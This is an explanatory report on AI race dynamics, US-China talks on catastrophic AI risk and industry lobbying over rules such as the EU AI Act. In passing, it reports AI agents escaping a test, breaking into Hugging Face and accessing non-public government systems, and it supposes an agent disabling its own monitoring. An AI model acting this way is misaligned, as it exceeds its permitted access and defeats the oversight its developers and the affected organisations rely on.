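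In every row, both teams score a disaster as 0 and have the same payoffs as each other. The chance of disaster still ranges from 0% to 80%, depending only on how much each team minds the other winning.

Fear of catastrophe does matter, because enmity is really a ratio:

e = (value of winning − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of disaster)

If a team values winning at 10, losing at 0 and disaster at −15, its enmity is 10/25 = 0.4. If it comes to value disaster at −40, its enmity falls to 10/50 = 0.2, which is low enough for total safety in the example. Rivals can therefore become more careful without liking each other more. But their fear of disaster has to be large compared with what they stand to lose to each other, and two rivals can fear disaster equally without meeting that condition.

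Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind will cut safety. Suppose each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1, and enmity is 0.5. By their formulas, the average chance of disaster is 42% if both teams know both capabilities, and zero if neither team knows even its own.

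This result probably depends on the teams choosing their safety levels only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of that research. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the only stable outcome is for them to pace themselves. At intermediate levels, either outcome is stable. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a firm that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

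There is some evidence that people behave roughly as the race models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices also increased a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the analysis of 338 participants, neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor a player's general appetite for risk made a significant difference to their choices. The opponent's previous move mattered much more. After an unsafe move, the odds that a player would also choose unsafe development were nearly twice as high, other things being equal.

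Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance, and their preregistered hypotheses failed. The evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely is also weaker than the title suggests, since the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt both sides. But the experiment suggests that strangers with no history of hostility will cut safety when they see a competitor do it.

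### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

Whether two rivals can agree to stop racing depends on what each would do if it were certain that the other would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still race, because racing leaves it better off whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would hold back too, and it races only because it fears that the other will.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task, is a trust dilemma. The table uses their illustrative payoffs, plus an invented row that turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma by changing one number:

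| A state's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race (trust dilemma) | 2 | 1 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 12 | 1 |

So the disagreement is about how good it would be to win the race alone. Katzke and Futerman think it would be bad, for reasons that follow from the case for racing. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would have reason to attack before it was finished. A state that lost control of something that powerful would itself be in danger. Even if the project succeeded, whoever controlled the system could dominate their own country.

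*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view and models the AI arms race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines each state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses while the other continues always loses. The formula omits catastrophe, on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a later one. The paper's conclusion follows almost automatically from that assumption.

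A subtler argument that racing is inevitable accounts for catastrophe but holds that it doesn't affect a state's decision to race. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster would hurt both states whichever one caused it, so it cancels out when a state decides whether to go first. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the result a "suicide region" in its commentary *Nuclear fallacy*. Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. However, the catastrophe cancels out only if somebody is going to build the technology anyway. If an agreement could stop both states, each would have to take the danger into account again.

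Both dilemmas can arise in the same model if the stakes vary. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing is assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states race when they are nearly level and value winning more than they fear catastrophe, and both pause when they fear it enough. Between these outcomes there is a trust dilemma, and also a case in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the finding that racing is sometimes rational does little to support that campaign.

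The type of dilemma determines what an agreement has to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, it has to make cheating cost more than it gains. In a trust dilemma, each side only needs enough confidence in the other. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, then with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs a state should hold back too when:

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p), so p > 1/9

An 11% chance that the rival will also hold back would be enough, which supports Katzke and Futerman's view that inspections could be far from perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to hold back alone. If a state scores that outcome as −100 instead of 0, it has to be about 93% sure that its rival will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman assume that states see domination by an adversary as a worst case, so the higher figure may be closer to reality. A trust dilemma between enemies can therefore be almost as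 hard to solve as a prisoner's dilemma.

### The cost of admitting danger

A government that thinks it is in a race also has reasons not to talk about danger. If officials say that a frontier model could escape human control, people will ask why they let companies build it. Critics at home can quote the admission to argue for stricter rules. The admission may also make the government look weak if the rival takes it as a sign of a coming slowdown. In a trust dilemma, that signal could be useful, because a rival that would prefer to hold back needs to know that the other side is worried too.

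In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders discussed international cooperation on AI with two Chinese scientists at a panel on Capitol Hill. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Chinese advocates of safety have a similar problem. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, one participant said that the American plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. These anecdotes don't show how many officials keep quiet because of the rivalry.

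Officials can acknowledge a danger of AI and still use the race to explain why nothing should be done about it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that both American parties are willing to sacrifice regulation for the sake of the race.

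### How securitization selects dangers

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to the state so that exceptional measures seem justified. In the original theory, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains it, someone declares an immediate and existential threat to something worth protecting, called the referent object. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, emergency measures become legitimate. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* adds that officials can securitize an issue through actions as well as words. For example, when Lutnick used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, he treated foreign access to a commercial product as a threat to the country.

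The referent object, meaning what a government is trying to protect, affects which dangers it notices. If the referent object is the state, the threat will usually be an enemy, but an AI agent that escapes from an American company was not sent by an enemy. This could explain why Trump's administration acted forcefully on hacking but did much less about loss of control.

Loss of control could threaten everyone, including the state. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who thought that states' failure to deal with threats to humanity was a serious problem for realist theories of international relations, since no state can survive without people. They reply that a state may worry more about a more likely threat to itself. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20%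 chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States will then go ahead even though it knows the danger to humanity.

Securitization can also strengthen the rivalry. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) concludes that securitization largely drives talk of an AI cold war, because officials and commentators see technology with both civilian and military uses as vital to national security. But securitization can help safety as well. CAISI's tests of whether AI models can help with biological and chemical weapons continued after the change of administration because they counted as security work.

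### Denying problems because of their solutions

Some officials may sincerely doubt that AI could escape control because they dislike what they would have to do about it. In *Solution Aversion*, the psychologists Campbell and Kay (2014) tested for this kind of reasoning about climate change. They gave Americans a scientific statement about rising temperatures along with a proposed solution, either government regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market approach, such as innovative green technology. The solution had no bearing on whether the statement was true, so it shouldn't have affected whether people believed it.

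*How solution aversion and global warming prescriptions polarize the climate debate* (2014) found that only 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as a statement said when the proposed solution was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. Democrats' beliefs did not change with the solution. But in another study, on crime, supporters of gun control became more sceptical when they disliked the implied solution. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell told Duke Today (2014).

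If officials more readily believe in dangers whose solutions they like, a government that wants to win a race should worry more about Chinese spies stealing its models than about dangers that call for pausing development. It should also take loss of control more seriously when the proposed solution is more research rather than a pause. America's AI Action Plan fits this prediction, since it opened with a race for dominance but also supported research on controlling AI systems.

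Campbell and Kay's study is only an analogy, because it did not cover AI or government officials, who have access to better evidence and expert advice. Their explanation also isn't purely political, since people dislike a solution partly because of their values, which may be those of a party, a profession or a whole society. But the swing between 22% and 55% shows that the beliefs people report about a danger can change within a single experiment while their values stay the same.

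### Is there really a race?

Researchers have worried about race rhetoric since before the current generation of AI. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of a race narrative from those of an actual race. They thought either could encourage people to cut corners on safety or increase the risk of conflict. They accepted that some rivalry was real, since companies were competing to hire from a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

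By 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh was criticizing the narrative more openly. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China's leaders had not set a national target of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. Most of their influential advisers doubted that AGI was close. Beijing mainly wanted companies to adopt AI to grow the economy, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. American companies nevertheless used the possibility of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

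Transformer's history supports this with more recent evidence. China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. This support is not independent, because the article draws on a paper its author wrote with ÓhÉigeartaigh and others. Both articles also predate the alarming events of summer 2026, which could have changed Chinese plans.

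Others think the contest is real and that holding back would be dangerous. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its owners complete dominance over everyone else, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, noted that Alibaba's head had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Roussel and colleagues quote the institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The historian Niall Ferguson also considers the race real, but finds that alarming. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

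The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the countries will compete over AI, and the Alibaba roadmap is a company's plan, not the Chinese state's. A bigger disagreement is whether anyone can win. Arbel and Tokson argue that nobody can, because knowledge leaks too quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched the approach four months later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, losing would be less harmful than Aschenbrenner fears, and enmity should be lower. The best reply is that AI may soon improve itself so fast that a small lead becomes permanent. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, but they can't rule it out.

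Believing in a race can lower safety even if the belief is false. *Are you really in a race?* reports that the Nazis decided against a full atomic bomb project in 1942, and the Soviet Union against a big build-up of long-range missiles in 1958. Both times, Americans who feared being overtaken sped up their own programmes. In the race model, a leader with enmity of 0.4 and a real lead of 0.4 does not need to give up any safety. If it wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.2, it will choose a safety level of 0.5 and accept an unnecessary 50% chance of disaster.

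The leader can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate its lead. If the real lead is 0.2 and the leader thinks it is 0.4, the leader chooses total safety and the follower overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.8. The chance of disaster is then about 20%, compared with 50% if the leader had known the truth. But the leader has lost, which is what people who warn against restraint fear. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding catastrophe should therefore worry more about overestimating rivals than underestimating them, and the reverse is true for someone who cares mainly about beating China.

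### Where enmity comes from

The race model assumes enmity without explaining it, so a defender of cultural explanations could argue that culture creates it. Perhaps Americans fear a Chinese victory because they are liberals who find Chinese ideas about the state threatening. Securitization theory gives this some support. As E-International Relations explains, naming a threat also means defining a community and an "other" that endangers it. Aschenbrenner's argument appeals to values, as did that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2024 wanted democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI.

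People with liberal values can differ in their level of enmity, however. Katzke and Futerman also want to protect liberal democracy, and they oppose racing partly because a victorious American project could destroy it. Amodei presumably still supported democracy when, in September 2026, he called for the industry to slow down. In the model, a greater fear of disaster would be enough to explain his change of position.

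Differences in moral tradition also don't predict very well which states will be enemies. Taiwan and South Korea share much of China's Confucian heritage, but American officials don't talk about having to beat them to superintelligence. Americans who fear a Chinese victory usually talk about the Communist Party and its military power, which are political rather than cultural concerns. A cultural theorist could reply that a tradition of strong central authority helped the party take and keep power, although Taiwan's democracy makes that harder to argue.

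Competition between companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic is better evidence, because cultural differences don't explain it. The companies share a country, a language and often former colleagues, and they still race each other. This shows that rivalry can reduce safety without a clash of traditions, but not that the United States and China would compete as intensely if they had the same traditions. Companies want profits and customers, while states also worry about invasion.

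## What Washington and Beijing acknowledge about catastrophic risk

In 2026 Donald Trump openly played down catastrophic AI risk but Xi Jinping did not, even though rivalry gives both governments reasons to keep quiet about the danger. Xi said several times that AI must stay under human control, and the two governments agreed to warn each other about AI incidents even while Trump was dismissing the need for new safeguards.

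### Denial and diplomacy in the same week

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Two days later Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change.

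Trump had not softened his position by 24 September, when he received Xi at the White House. In a post that morning, quoted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" The next day his administration announced that it had agreed to the incident channel.

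These positions can be reconciled. Trump was rejecting rules that could slow American companies down, whereas Bessent was offering to share information. A government can warn another government about an accident while its companies keep developing models at full speed. Trump made much the same distinction at the summit, where he accepted the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the race model, precautions are a disadvantage because they take time, but sending an alert takes almost none.

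The two men also spoke to different audiences. Critics who want stricter rules at home would find a president's warning to the General Assembly much more useful than a Treasury secretary's description of talks about "shared risks".

Trump's comparison with climate change is harder to explain away. He has long dismissed climate warnings, and someone who thought AI warnings equally baseless would have little use for an alert system. Part of the answer may be solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem when one dislikes the proposed remedy, which Campbell and Kay found in Republicans' beliefs about the climate. Trump made the comparison while arguing against global control of AI, and he may find the danger easier to accept when the remedy is a channel that Washington itself runs.

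### What China says about human control

Standing next to Trump on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". In Shenzhen on 19 November, he wanted the two countries to coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

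Roytburg noticed that Xi's words in Washington closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before. But Xi had no need to borrow them, because China had already called for AI to always remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Chinese leaders have therefore acknowledged the danger in much the same terms for three years. Xi has been in charge throughout, so the consistency could come from either a lasting tradition or his continued leadership.

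The language of human control is weak evidence of any particular political tradition, because politicians from many traditions use it. Andy Burnham based his Manchester Compact on the principle that humans must keep control. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that the priority was to "retain human judgment and control", and Bessent wanted human judgment "firmly in command". Communist, Labour, Muslim and Republican politicians can all endorse human control because the phrase doesn't specify which humans would have control or what they would have to give up to keep it.

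Along with this message, Xi has objected to stretching the idea of national security, which is the Chinese government's usual complaint about American limits on chip exports. He therefore acknowledges that AI is dangerous but denies that this justifies keeping the technology from China.

### What each government requires at home

China has had binding rules for public AI services since August 2023, but officials wrote them mainly to control information. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values". If a service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so an agent could escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, before the rules applied to it.

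Chinese officials address catastrophic risk more directly in their guidance. In September 2025 a national standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The threshold in Trump's June 2026 order depends only on hacking ability. But the framework is guidance rather than law, so it is better evidence of what Chinese officials worry about than of what Chinese companies have to do.

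The three parts of each country's position look like this:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges | Trump dismisses the warnings; Bessent speaks of shared risks | Xi says AI must always stay under human control |
| Requires at home | Voluntary early access to some models; brief export controls on two of them | Assessment and registration of many public services; guidance on catastrophic risks |
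| Has agreed with the other | A dialogue, an incident channel and, according to Bessent, human involvement in military decisions | A dialogue and an incident channel |

The gap between the two countries is widest in the first row. On domestic rules, each government has real power over its companies but has used it mainly for purposes other than reducing catastrophic risk, China for censorship and the United States to keep a hacking tool from foreigners.

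### What Beijing gains by looking responsible

A Chinese leader can easily look like the responsible one when the American president says that AI needs no new guardrails. Roytburg makes this point about the Washington summit, where Xi could appear cautious while Trump claimed that China shared his hands-off approach. A reputation for caution could also help Xi seek looser chip controls, one of his main requests that week, because they are easier to ask for if other governments see China as a careful developer.

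China is also using AI to win allies. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presented the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. This appeals to governments that cannot afford to train their own frontier models, but sharing AI does little to prevent a catastrophe unless the members also share ways of controlling it.

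China has done less than Xi's speeches would suggest. It signed the Bletchley declaration, but has not joined the Seoul ministerial statement, the later declarations on military AI or the September 2026 call for mandatory testing. The American record is no better, but it is consistent with what Trump says.

Trump's claim that China wanted to leave AI where it was also has some truth to it. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the official results of Xi's visit. AI is the seventh item, and nothing on the list would limit what either country's companies may build. If Xi asked for such limits, neither government has said so.

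Xi may still be sincere, since the Chinese Communist Party has an obvious interest in preventing anything it cannot control, including an AI system. But his statements require him to give up little, so they are weaker evidence of his beliefs than a commitment that required a large sacrifice.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The first meeting was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, soon after Anthropic showed how good its Mythos model was at hacking. In a CNBC interview at the time, quoted in Awesome Capital's blog post *Bessent* (2026), Bessent said the two "AI superpowers" would set up a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors.

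Bessent doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead, and wanted to write "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangements and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

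China had its own reasons to talk. Xi seemed to want to gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026). A more hopeful assessment from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the leaders with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. But the leaders did not formally establish an AI dialogue in May.

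Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation (training a model on another model's output). The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days after the accusation, Bessent and He discussed how to warn each other about accidents.

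The two governments announced the September agreement in nearly identical sentences, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and open a channel for incidents. The announcements differed mainly in what they called the technology. The White House used "Super Intelligence" and said that both sides had agreed to the term, but the Chinese government's English text uses "AI" throughout. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

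On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would be the most useful part of the dialogue for preventing a loss of control, since it deals with models before they can do harm outside the laboratory. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China did not include testing in its public summary, so the American official was more specific on this subject than the Chinese, who are supposedly more worried.

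On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Three days later Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi asked for cooperation on safety, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

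The most striking result of Shenzhen was the understanding on military AI, but most of what is public about it comes from Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it to CNBC in at least two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second version would allow a drone to choose its own targets during an operation ordered by a general, but the first would not.

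Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military AI, only Xi's general appeal for human control, which Bessent may have interpreted generously. The account also does not report that the November session of the AI dialogue took place.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They will probably spend much of that meeting on trade, because they still have to settle a set of tariff cuts and their truce expires on 10 January 2027. By July, American officials had cut back the wider G20 agenda and saw Miami as a backdrop for the two leaders, according to sources quoted in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026).

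The AI dialogue is closely tied to these trade negotiations. Bessent and He are economic officials, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September exchange within their trade consultations. This link gives the dialogue powerful sponsors and regular meetings, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it.

### When either side would use the channel

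Neither government has said who would staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

OpenAI has disclosed an incident that shows how this could happen. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models got into non-public parts of a government health statistics service in Australia, an American ally. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Chinese officials would have had good reason to suspect American spies.

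Whether a government would report such an incident depends on what it gains. Let p be the probability that the rival will notice the incident and take it for an attack, L the damage if it does, and c the cost of owning up, which includes embarrassment and revealing what the model can do. If a warning always prevents the mistake, the government should send one when:

pL > c

If L is 100 and c is 5, the government should send a warning whenever p is above 5%. An agent loose in a Chinese bank, with a p of perhaps 20%, would qualify. An agent that disables its own monitoring inside an American laboratory would not, because Chinese officials would never notice it. The second incident might be much better evidence that people are losing control of AI, but the American government would have no reason to report it through the channel.

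Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel does not require the two sides to trust each other strategically first, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. This is true of setting it up. Using it takes a little more trust, because the rival has to believe the warning. If it does so with probability q, the condition becomes:

pqL > c

With q at 20%, disclosing the bank incident is worth only 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4, less than the 5 the government would lose by doing so, so it keeps quiet. Sun's practical suggestions of named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would make a warning more believable, and might make admitting an incident less embarrassing.

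Earlier channels between the two countries have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The new arrangement also does not include companies, which would usually be the first to know about an incident. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, called the channel an easily achievable confidence-building measure but expected it to do little to slow the competition.

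### Who gets to define the danger

Some Chinese critics argue that defining AI risk has become part of the rivalry between the United States and China. If American officials decide which models are dangerous and which tests prove that a model is safe, they also gain considerable influence over who may build frontier models and buy the chips to train them. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, made a similar complaint at the Security Council, warning that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

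Bessent's remarks support these critics' case. He wanted the arrangements to include American values before taking them to the rest of the world, and in November he said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If a model has to be American to count as safe, a Chinese company can't meet that standard, however careful it is.

A definition of AI risk can serve someone's interests and still be correct. Hackers who use a Chinese model to break into a hospital do real damage, even if American companies benefit when officials point it out. China's definition is equally convenient, because when Chinese officials describe unequal access to AI as a major problem, the obvious solution is to lift US export controls.

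This argument also makes narrow technical cooperation more attractive. Washington and Beijing could agree that an AI agent should not enter a bank's computers even if they disagree about whose values AI should have. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. This approach resembles Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, although the obstacle here is suspicion more than philosophical disagreement.

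### Does rivalry explain the pattern?

Each government talks most readily about dangers that the other would have to fix. American officials name theft by Chinese companies, cyberattacks using Chinese models and a Chinese lead in AI. Chinese officials name unequal access to technology and loss of control, which at the frontier is currently a problem mostly for American companies. A rule that applied above some level of capability would also affect American models first, because they are slightly ahead. Xi can therefore call for human control knowing that it would affect American companies sooner than Chinese ones.

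Moral tradition explains this less well. If the fear of AI as a dangerous new species were mainly Western, as Younas's account of the traditions might suggest, Trump should sound more worried than Xi about losing control. A defender of the cultural explanation could fairly reply that Xi's words reflect an old Chinese concern with order, and that Trump is only one American. But a concern with order would lead us to expect firm limits on frontier models inside China, and the binding rules there deal mostly with what chatbots tell the public.

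Rivalry as an explanation has a different weakness, since it can seem to fit anything. Rivals may deny a danger to avoid slowing down, warn about it to slow the other side, or talk to each other because they fear war. An explanation that covers all three doesn't predict much. A more testable version is that rivals will accept measures that leave their speed unchanged and refuse those that would slow them both. The dialogue, the incident channel and the military understanding all fit this version. A joint limit on training, or inspectors who could delay a release, would count against it, but the two governments have announced neither.

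The idea that the United States must beat China in AI can support either denial of catastrophic risk or warnings about it. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins", and played down the need to slow development. That same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown on safety grounds in an essay that also described a Chinese lead as a grave danger. Both men want the United States to stay ahead, so that wish cannot explain why only Amodei called for restraint.

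New evidence probably mattered too. Trump and Xi discussed a dialogue in May and established one in September. The leaders and the rivalry were the same at both meetings, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in between. Diplomacy is often slow, so the governments might have finished the agreement by September anyway. But they had more reason to propose an alert system for AI incidents just after a serious one.

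If Bessent was right in May that the United States was willing to discuss AI because it was ahead, the talks also depend on who is leading. China has reason to want restraint while it is behind. On that reasoning, American interest should fade as China catches up, and so should Xi's enthusiasm for limits if Chinese companies take the lead. Lim and Kok describe China as only slightly behind, so these predictions may soon be testable.

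## Industrial interests for and against safety rules

A safety rule can cost a few companies a lot of money while giving everyone else a small reduction in risk that they may never notice. The companies therefore have much more reason to lobby than any individual voter. If industrial interests explain national positions, we would expect governments to resist rules that hurt their own companies and accept rules that fall mainly on foreign ones. But AI companies disagree with each other. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the United Nations for more than their own government would accept.

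### How companies influence rules

The most visible method is campaign money. The Campaign Legal Center, an American group that wants tighter limits on political spending, found in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Companies lobby the winners once they take office.

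Companies also have information that officials need. When AISI warned Burnham that AI was speeding up its own development, it relied partly on the companies' figures. A company can also move abroad or keep its newest models out of a country with strict rules, and a government may fear this even if nobody has threatened it. This fear was Reynolds's reason for not passing a British law alone. In a country with few AI companies, a developer can argue that it is a national champion and that heavy regulation would leave the country dependent on foreigners.

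Safety rules can benefit some of the companies that have to follow them. Suppose compliance costs every developer $100 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but half the revenue of one with sales of $200 million. If the smaller company closes and the larger one earns an extra $120 million a year from its customers, the larger company is $20 million a year better off after paying for compliance. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's, and this is one way it can happen.

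A rule that slows AI development affects companies differently from one that requires paperwork. Rich companies can't simply pay to avoid a delay, and the company closest to releasing a powerful model may lose the most from it. So the details of a proposal matter more than whether a company says it wants regulation.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the AI Act

France, Germany and Italy backed the Bletchley Declaration at the start of November 2023, acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. On 9 November, at a meeting to negotiate the EU's AI Act, they opposed binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build applications. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called their opposition a sudden U-turn. The European Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

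The three governments wanted codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). The law would still have covered high-risk applications built on the models. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they followed the codes.

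Taylor Wessing and Verfassungsblog attributed the governments' position to pressure from European AI companies, particularly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, noted that Aleph Alpha had funding from the German industrial giants SAP and Bosch and enthusiastic support from the German government. Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, a close ally of Macron who had been his digital economy minister until the previous year, led its lobbying.

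None of this proves that the companies changed the governments' minds. According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the three governments argued in their joint paper that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems, not in the technology itself. The Commission's original 2021 draft had also concentrated on uses, so the governments hadn't invented this principle for Mistral's benefit. Italy had no AI company as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha, so the national-champion argument explains its position less well.

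But the principle works badly for loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them. A law that covered only applications would not have addressed the danger the three governments acknowledged at Bletchley.

European business was also divided. Meyer reports that industry lobbied hard against regulating foundation models, but the creative sector lobbied for it, largely because it wanted developers to disclose where their training data came from. Like Mistral, the creative sector was acting in its own interest, which happened to favour a rule that safety campaigners also wanted.

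The Parliament rejected self-regulation. The Commission then proposed a compromise that would require developers of particularly powerful models to document them and accept official monitoring. The final Act contains binding duties for general-purpose models, so three of Europe's most powerful governments and their industries got only part of what they wanted.

Three years later, Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call, a declaration much closer to the 2023 codes of conduct than to a law with fines. Mistral may have signed because it had become more worried about loss of control, but it could do so without changing its mind about regulation.

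### What Europe postponed in 2026

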